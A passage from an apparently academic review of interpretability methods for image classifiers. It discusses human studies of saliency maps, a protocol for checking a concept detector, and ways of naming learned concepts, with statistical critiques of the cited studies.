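*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students to rate whether plain gradient maps gave them enough information and whether they trusted the classification. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) asked people which map was clearest and most accurate. Given the results above, high ratings on such questions are weak evidence that anyone understood the model. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) instead used a question with a right answer. Its 200 participants saw maps of photographs containing at least two objects and had to say which object the model was focusing on.

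### How readings go wrong

People may expect a heat map to highlight the named object and judge the map by how well it does. In *HIVE*, participants did slightly worse at picking the right map when the true class names were added to the everyday photographs. Kim, Meister and colleagues suspect that the names led people to prefer maps that fitted the object. But their other data don't fully support this, because confidence in a prediction was almost unrelated to how well its Grad-CAM map covered the object.

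A related mistake is to check for the expected part and ignore everything else. *When more precision is worse* (2026) studied ratings of concept-based explanations, not heat maps. People gave the same ratings whether the background was constant or varied, as long as the relevant features were right. The paper interprets this to mean that people don't mind if a system also uses irrelevant features. A viewer with the same habit would approve a "yellow leg" map that was as bright on the head as on the legs.

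Selected examples can make a concept detector look better or worse than it is. Huang and colleagues found that the maps of a standard concept bottleneck model (CBM) on ResNet-18 hit the right part 22.6 per cent of the time. A hundred such maps would contain about 23 hits, enough to fill a six-map figure with hits alone. If hits were independent, six maps drawn at random would all be hits only about once in 7,500 tries.

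Someone who sees only one concept's map can't tell whether the other concepts' maps look the same, as they did for many bird and X-ray concepts. The *HIVE* results suggest that comparing maps helps. People could hardly tell right predictions from wrong ones when they saw one map at a time, but they made good use of four maps when the network was right. This is only indirect support, because the two tasks differ in more than the number of maps.

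Labarta and colleagues compared two blue-to-red colour scales with Cividis, a blue-to-yellow scale designed for people with colour-vision deficiencies, and found similar performance with all three. Participants with visual impairments reported lower confidence, and Cividis did not close the gap and sometimes widened it. The experiment doesn't show that the scale is unimportant, because nearly everyone was guessing and even a much better scale could hardly have raised accuracy.

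*HIVE* tests colour reading more directly. BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches, chooses the class whose map has the most red and the least blue. Participants looking at four such maps of a bird could therefore find the network's choice just by comparing colours. They chose correctly 50.4 per cent of the time when the network was right and 30.0 per cent when it was wrong. People evidently find it difficult to add up colour over an irregular area, and printing the total for each map would make this unnecessary.

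### A viewing protocol

The following procedure for checking a "yellow leg" detector is meant to prevent these errors. None of these studies tested the whole procedure, and some steps have better evidence than others.

1. **Write down the predictions first.** The viewer notes what the maps should look like if the detector uses the legs, and what they should look like if it recognises the species by its head. For example, the leg should be the brightest region in at least 25 of 30 photographs. This makes it harder to explain away a surprising map afterwards, but none of these studies tested the step. The warning given to the SmoothGrad users is the closest comparison, and it did not help them.

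2. **Draw the photographs at random, then add a targeted set.** Thirty random photographs in which the legs are visible give a fair picture of ordinary behaviour. They are poor at catching rare shortcuts. If a cue appears in 1 per cent of photographs, there is a 74 per cent chance that none of the thirty contains it, and it takes about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of including one. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds that maps may not reveal a shortcut in every image even when the model uses it consistently. For a suspected cue, Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise mapping images that contain it, for the output it is supposed to favour.

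3. **Put several concepts side by side.** For each photograph, the viewer also draws the maps for three unrelated concepts, such as crown colour, on the same colour scale and with the total for each body part printed underneath. A colleague who can't see the names then tries to pick out the leg map. Guessing would succeed about 7 or 8 times in 30, and 13 or more successes would happen by luck only about 2 per cent of the time. Success would show that the maps differ in the expected way, though not that they are faithful. This step has the best support, from the bird maps that looked alike and, less directly, from *HIVE*.

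4. **Mix in maps from a control model.** A copy of the network with randomised weights shows how much of the picture would appear in the map without any learning. The case for this step comes from tests of the maps themselves, some of which barely changed when the weights did. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives a reason to care about such maps. Its participants studied five of a classifier's decisions and then predicted seven new ones. People who had seen maps of what generally stands out in a picture, which contained no information about the classifier, did worse than people who had seen no maps. For a suspected shortcut such as a text tag, a network trained without the tag is a better control than a random one, because the tag can light up in both trained networks.

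5. **Record an answer and a confidence rating, then edit the photographs.** Recolouring the legs in some of the thirty gives the viewer a score to compare with that confidence. Participants in *HIVE* rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after learning how they had done. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and none said they had done better.

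## Giving a learned concept a name

Checking a "yellow leg" detector starts from a name that came with the training labels. Sinha and Zhang (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* that when a method learns concepts without labels, the people using the model have to work out what the concepts mean.

### Five names for one red wing

Suppose a direction scores highest on photographs of male red-winged blackbirds, which are black with a red patch on each shoulder, and every heat map is bright on the patch. The direction could be named "red", "wing", "feather texture", "red wing" or the name of the species, since a detector for the species might well use its most distinctive mark. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, point out that heat maps only show which regions influence a decision. Here, all five names are consistent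 with the same region. More photographs of male red-winged blackbirds won't help to choose between the names, because whichever name is right, the photographs should score high and their heat maps should be bright on the patch.

The useful pictures are those that should score differently depending on which name is right:

| Picture | "Red" | "Wing" | "Feather texture" | "Red-winged blackbird" | "Red wing" |
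|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A red car | high | low | low | low | low |
| A sparrow with a brown wing in view | low | high | high | low | low |
| A close-up of a sparrow's breast | low | low | high | low | low |
| A male red-winged blackbird with the patch recoloured black | low | high | high | high | low |
| A sparrow with its wing recoloured red | high | high | high | low | high |

Each name has its own pattern of scores across the first four pictures. But the only evidence for "red wing" would be four low scores, and a detector for something nobody had thought of, such as a bright patch on dark feathers, would produce the same four. The recoloured sparrow adds a picture that should score high if "red wing" is the right name. To rule out "bright patch", someone would have to repaint the blackbird's shoulder yellow, and every further candidate needs its own picture.

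If each picture has only two outcomes, $n$ pictures can distinguish at most $2^n$ names, so choosing among 20,000 words takes at least 15 pictures. Real scores can also fall between those two outcomes. A direction that scores 0.4 on the car and 0.9 on the red-winged sparrow responds to red, but more strongly to red on a wing, which no single word describes.

### What people call the same maps

In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) measured how well people agree when they name concepts from heat maps. They took a bird classifier trained on CUB and, for each of 12 species, added a small network that condenses 4,096 features into five with almost no loss of accuracy. For every photograph, they kept the smallest set of features that supplied 90 per cent of the evidence for the species. They drew a gradient-based map for each feature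 kept, producing 1,502 maps for 691 photographs. Five annotators, working on one species at a time, grouped the maps and named the groups. The interface did not sort the maps by feature, and the annotators could leave any map unnamed.

For most species, 20 to 40 per cent of the maps stayed unnamed. The five annotators largely agreed on which ones. Most often all five named a map, and the next most common outcome was that none did. Some of the unnamed maps were bright along the edge of the picture or on the background, and Hamidi-Haines and colleagues regard these as possible warnings about the classifier. Others made sense to the annotator but had too few similar maps to form a group.

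The researchers then matched each annotator's groups with every other annotator's. When each group could match only one of the other person's, 78 per cent of the maps that both people had named fell into matching groups. When one person's group could match several of the other's, 91 per cent did.

The names matched less well than the groups did. Under one-to-one matching, the two names meant the same thing for 57 per cent of the maps. For 98 per cent, the names either meant the same thing or one included the other, but this is a generous standard because "wing" and "wing and eye" count as compatible.

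Annotators sometimes differed in how finely they divided the bird. One used "wing" for what another split into "open wing" and "body". One person's "eye" group matched three of another's, named "head", "eye" and "head and wing". Hamidi-Haines and colleagues suggest that some people name only the brightest spot while others also count the dimmer areas around it. That would hardly explain why "feet" was matched with "wing shape". Agreement also varied widely by species, with matched names equivalent for 98 per cent of the maps of red-winged blackbirds and 35 per cent of those of black-capped vireos.

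Nearly all the published names are body parts, and the study's design encouraged this. A person who sees only red-winged blackbirds can't tell whether a concept should be named "wing" or "red wing". One annotator's names traced 88 per cent of the vireo predictions to the eye alone, but an adult black-capped vireo has a red iris and a broad white ring around the eye, so "eye" could mean either feature or the contrast between them. The annotators' agreement was mostly about where the maps were bright.

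The names also varied between maps of the same feature. On average, only about half of a feature's named maps had its most common name. Five people could therefore agree on a name for every map and still not have one name for the feature.

In *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023) used a program to group the channels of a cat-and-dog classifier that respond in the same places. The program drew maps by hiding patches of the image, without using gradients. Twenty-four people, 11 of them computer experts, looked at 12 sets of 16 pictures and said which part of the animal was highlighted. In each set, one or two of the 13 possible parts received most of the votes.

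This is weaker support for naming than it seems, because the question allowed only body parts as answers, so nobody could reply "dark fur". Even with that restriction, the answers for one group of channels were "eye" on cats and "muzzle" and "paws" on dogs, so no single part name fits the group. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues also tried the method on bird classifiers, using a program to look up the nearest of CUB's annotated parts. The two most common parts together accounted for only about a fifth of a group's maps.

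People differ far more when they can choose the concepts freely. Eschner, Kramml and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis*, asked 20 people to describe what varied across 100 generated pictures of people at work. After merging synonyms, the researchers counted 343 concepts. About 60 per cent came from only one participant each, and the most common, "male", came from 15. Eleven concepts, including "tattoos" and "siren", matched none of the pictures, so some participants had evidently written down what they expected to find.

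Participants in that study listed concepts for an image collection, with no model to explain, and could list as many as they liked. Five people naming one set of heat maps have much less room to differ. In a later step, crowdworkers judged whether each of the 343 concepts was present in each picture, with at least three workers per pair. Only 1.4 per cent of the 34,300 pairs needed an expert to settle them, though a two-to-one vote counted as settled. This result is more encouraging for naming, because people seem to find it much easier to check a proposed concept than to come up with the same one.

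### Asking people to sort pictures instead

Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, replaced the request for a name with a test that has right and wrong answers. A person sees ten pictures from a group that a network has formed, followed by two new pictures, and has to pick the one that belongs to the group. The coherence of group $c$ is the share of correct picks:

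$$C(\mathcal{X}_c) = \Pr\big[\text{the person picks } x_0 \text{ over } x_1\big], \qquad x_0 \in \mathcal{X}_c,\; x_1 \notin \mathcal{X}_c$$

Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time. To measure describability, the researchers kept the two new pictures and replaced the ten examples with a short description. If people still choose correctly, the description has captured what the network groups together, at least well enough to predict where the network will put a new picture.

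The groups came from SeLa and MoCo, two methods that train a network on photographs without labels. The researchers made 3,000 groups with each, and sorted them by purity, which is high when most of the pictures in a group share one label in ImageNet, a large labelled photograph collection. They used two kinds of wrong answer: a random picture from outside the group, and a picture from the most similar other group. These are the percentages of correct picks for the least and most pure groups:

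| Groups | Examples, random distractor | Examples, similar distractor | Description by a person | Description by a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa, least pure | 71.8 | 55.3 | 84.2 | 78.7 |
| SeLa, most pure | 98.8 | 72.2 | 98.8 | 97.3 |
| MoCo, least pure | 89.8 | 56.8 | 78.3 | 83.7 |
| MoCo, most pure | 99.2 | 74.8 | 98.5 | 97.3 |
| ImageNet classes | 99.0 | not tested | 95.6 | not tested |

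Across all levels of purity, coherence ranged from 71.8 to 100 per cent with random distractors and from 55.3 to 74.8 per cent with similar ones. These scores include lucky guesses. If people guess whenever they don't know the answer, a score of $a$ means they knew it for a share $2a - 1$ of the picks. At 63 per cent, a typical score with similar distractors, they knew the answer about a quarter of the time. Scores with similar distractors were low partly because the methods made three times as many groups as ImageNet has classes, and probably split some concepts into several groups that are hard to tell apart.

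Many groups of moderate purity scored above 95 per cent with random distractors, so people can understand a group that matches no ImageNet class. For example, one network separated beach volleyball from indoor volleyball, which ImageNet doesn't distinguish. A method that names groups from a fixed list of labels would have called both "volleyball".

People mostly did slightly worse with descriptions than with examples. They did better with descriptions in the least pure SeLa groups, because they could tell what to look for from a phrase like "low quality photo" but not from ten blurry pictures of different things. Even for ImageNet classes, scores fell by 3.4 points when people saw the class name instead of the examples, perhaps because some of the names mean little to most people.

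The description scores are far higher than the example scores with similar distractors, so the descriptions were evidently tested only against easy, random distractors. "Bird with a red wing" would score very well as a description of a group made up entirely of red-winged blackbirds if the distractor were a random photograph of a kitchen. A test of a detector's name should use a distractor that shares everything with the group except the named property, such as the blackbird with its patch recoloured. Laina and colleagues tested groups of whole pictures without heat maps, and nobody has shown how much a map would add.

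### Fetching new pictures for a name

A name can also be treated as a hypothesis. If "buffet" is the right name for a neuron, new pictures of buffets should activate it and other pictures should not. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues tested names this way in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), using the 64 neurons in a late layer of a scene classifier. For each neuron, a program searched about two million Wikipedia categories for the one that best separated pictures with strong activation from pictures with little or none. The researchers then collected up to 200 pictures from Google Images for each label and confirmed the 20 labels for which at least 80 per cent of the tested pictures activated the neuron.

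According to the 2023 paper, a picture counted only if it reached 80 per cent of the neuron's maximum activation, but the paper's own figures rule this out. The crosswalk neuron has a maximum of 10.90, so the threshold would be 8.72. In the final check, 91 per cent of the crosswalk pictures supposedly reached that threshold, yet their average activation was 4.17. A follow-up, *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024), gives the same percentages for several neurons as the share of pictures with any activation above zero. The threshold was therefore probably much lower than stated.

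| Label | Pictures fetched for the label that activate the neuron | Other pictures that activate it |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| Buffet | 83.6% | 32.7% |
| Skyscraper (neuron 22) | 99.4% | 54.9% |
| Building | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Central reservation | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| Dishcloth and toaster | 16.0% | 39.1% |

The confirmation rule uses only the middle column. It rejects "dishcloth and toaster" but accepts "central reservation" (the strip between a road's two carriageways) for a neuron that is active on 85 per cent of the pictures fetched for other labels. The rule would confirm any name for a neuron that responded to every picture.

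The 2024 paper deals with this by attaching an "error margin" to each name, the share of pictures without the concept that still activate the neuron. For "buffet", this falls from 32.7 to 12.4 per cent when only activations above a fifth of the neuron's maximum count. Dalal and colleagues then tested the names on photographs from ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes, using extra annotations by crowdworkers. The margin for "buffet" more than doubled, to 25.8 per cent, while the margin for "building and dome" fell from 45.1 to 5.9 per cent. Error margins evidently depend a good deal on which pictures are used as examples without the concept.

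They also interpret the 12.4 per cent as the chance that a buffet detection is wrong, which is a different quantity. Let $\pi$ be the share of pictures that show a buffet, $t$ the share of those that activate the neuron, and $q$ the share of the others that do. Then

$$P(\text{no buffet} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{(1-\pi)\,q}{(1-\pi)\,q + \pi\,t}$$

With $q = 0.124$ and $t = 0.836$, the highest $t$ can be at this threshold, 13 per cent of detections are wrong if half of all pictures show a buffet, and 94 per cent are wrong if one in a hundred does. Someone who takes this neuron's activation to mean that an ordinary photograph shows a buffet would therefore nearly always be mistaken, even though the name "buffet" passed its test.

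Sometimes a name fits a group of neurons better than any single neuron in it. Neurons 22, 54 and 63 all respond to skyscrapers. They are active together on 95.4 per cent of skyscraper pictures and 29.1 per cent of other pictures, whereas neuron 22 is active on 54.9 per cent of the other pictures.

Another weakness of pictures fetched by keyword is that they include the concept's usual surroundings. An image search for "crosswalk" also returns roads, kerbs and cars. The crosswalk neuron responded to some pictures from other searches that showed other parts of roads, several of which contained bushes. It also responded to 48 per cent of the pictures fetched for "bushes". Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that such neurons could be responding to colours, contrasts or the arrangement of lines. Separating "crosswalk" from "road" requires pictures of a road with the stripes edited out, or of the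 stripes painted on a gym floor.

Generated pictures make such combinations easier to get. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes in words what visual neurons in monkeys respond to, generates pictures from each description, and shifts and resizes them to get the strongest response. In V4, an area in the middle of the visual system, the best picture drove 96.1 per cent of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses. As a control, unrelated pictures were shifted and resized in the same way, and these drove only 8.8 per cent of neurons above that level, so most of the effect came from the content of the descriptions. Words worked less well for V1, the first visual area of the cortex. For 43 per cent of the V1 neurons tested, the method found no effective description of what suppresses them. Early layers of an image classifier may well contain detectors that are just as hard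 to put into words.

### Names chosen by a program

A large sparse autoencoder can have thousands of directions, far more than anyone wants to name by hand. Rao and colleagues name them without looking at any pictures. They train the autoencoder on activations from CLIP, the network that matches pictures with text, so a direction and a word can be compared as lists of numbers of the same kind. Each direction $p_c$ gets the word from a vocabulary $V$ whose CLIP encoding $T(v)$ points most nearly the same way:

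$$\text{name}(c) = \arg\max_{v \in V}\; \cos\big(p_c,\, T(v)\big)$$

The names describe the concepts at least roughly. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs in which land birds always stood in front of land and water birds in front of water, then tested it on photographs that mixed the birds and backgrounds. When they used the names to keep only concepts related to birds, accuracy rose from 82.8 to 89.4 per cent, and when they removed those concepts it fell to 60.8. These effects would be unlikely if the names had misdescribed the concepts. But the experiment needed the names only to distinguish birds from backgrounds, so it wouldn't have revealed a concept named "wing" that should have been named "feather".

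The vocabulary was the 20,000 most common English words. Two directions that were both named "bridge" responded to different kinds of bridge, and when the researchers added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, each direction got the matching name. When they removed "bridge", the names became "Prague" and "Lisbon", two cities with a well-known bridge of the matching kind. The formula always returns some word, even if nothing on the list fits. With only single words on the list, the blackbird direction couldn't be named "red wing" and would have to be "red", "wing", "blackbird" or something worse. Although the formula picks the name, people still choose the list, which limits the distinctions a name can express.

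Raters judged the names more accurate than those an earlier method gave to CLIP's own units. They also found some directions with a clear common theme but the wrong name, and others with no recognisable theme. Directions without a theme were more common where even the closest word had a low similarity to the direction. A low similarity is therefore a useful signal to leave a direction unnamed, though someone has to choose the cutoff.

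CLIP is also poor at detecting the details people care about. Eschner and colleagues checked whether it gave higher similarity to pictures that contained a participant's concept than to pictures that didn't. For the median participant, it did this at least moderately well for only 20.3 per cent of the concepts. It did better on the most popular concepts, reaching that level for 15 of 24. They used a small, old version of CLIP, and note that current vision-language models describe scenes much better but take several seconds per picture.

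A better model doesn't remove the problem of the red wing. If it sees only the top-scoring pictures, and they all show male red-winged blackbirds, it can no more tell than a person could whether the concept is the red wing or the species. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) therefore gives vision-language models contrasting examples as well. The program of Laina and colleagues used a simpler contrast. It captioned every picture in a group and chose the caption closest to the group's other captions and furthest from those of other groups. In an automatic check with pictures from a search engine, leaving out the comparison with other groups lowered accuracy from 91.2 to 89.5 per cent. The usefulness of a contrast depends on what it contains. A black-winged blackbird would help to decide between "red wing" and the species, but a photograph of a kitchen would not, so whoever designs the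 selection of examples has already narrowed down the possible names.

The last step is deciding whether to accept a name. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) cut the cost of a crowdsourced comparison of five naming methods from an estimated $108,000 to $720, and found that one of them, Linear Explanations, did clearly best. Other projects use a model for the check, with rules written by people. In *BrainExplore* (2025), which looks for visual concepts in human brain activity, a model labels whether each picture shows a proposed concept, and a colour counts only if it covers a dominant region of the picture. Under that rule, a photograph of a male red-winged blackbird doesn't show "red". If a learned direction responded to red of any size, top-scoring pictures like this one would count as evidence against the correct name.
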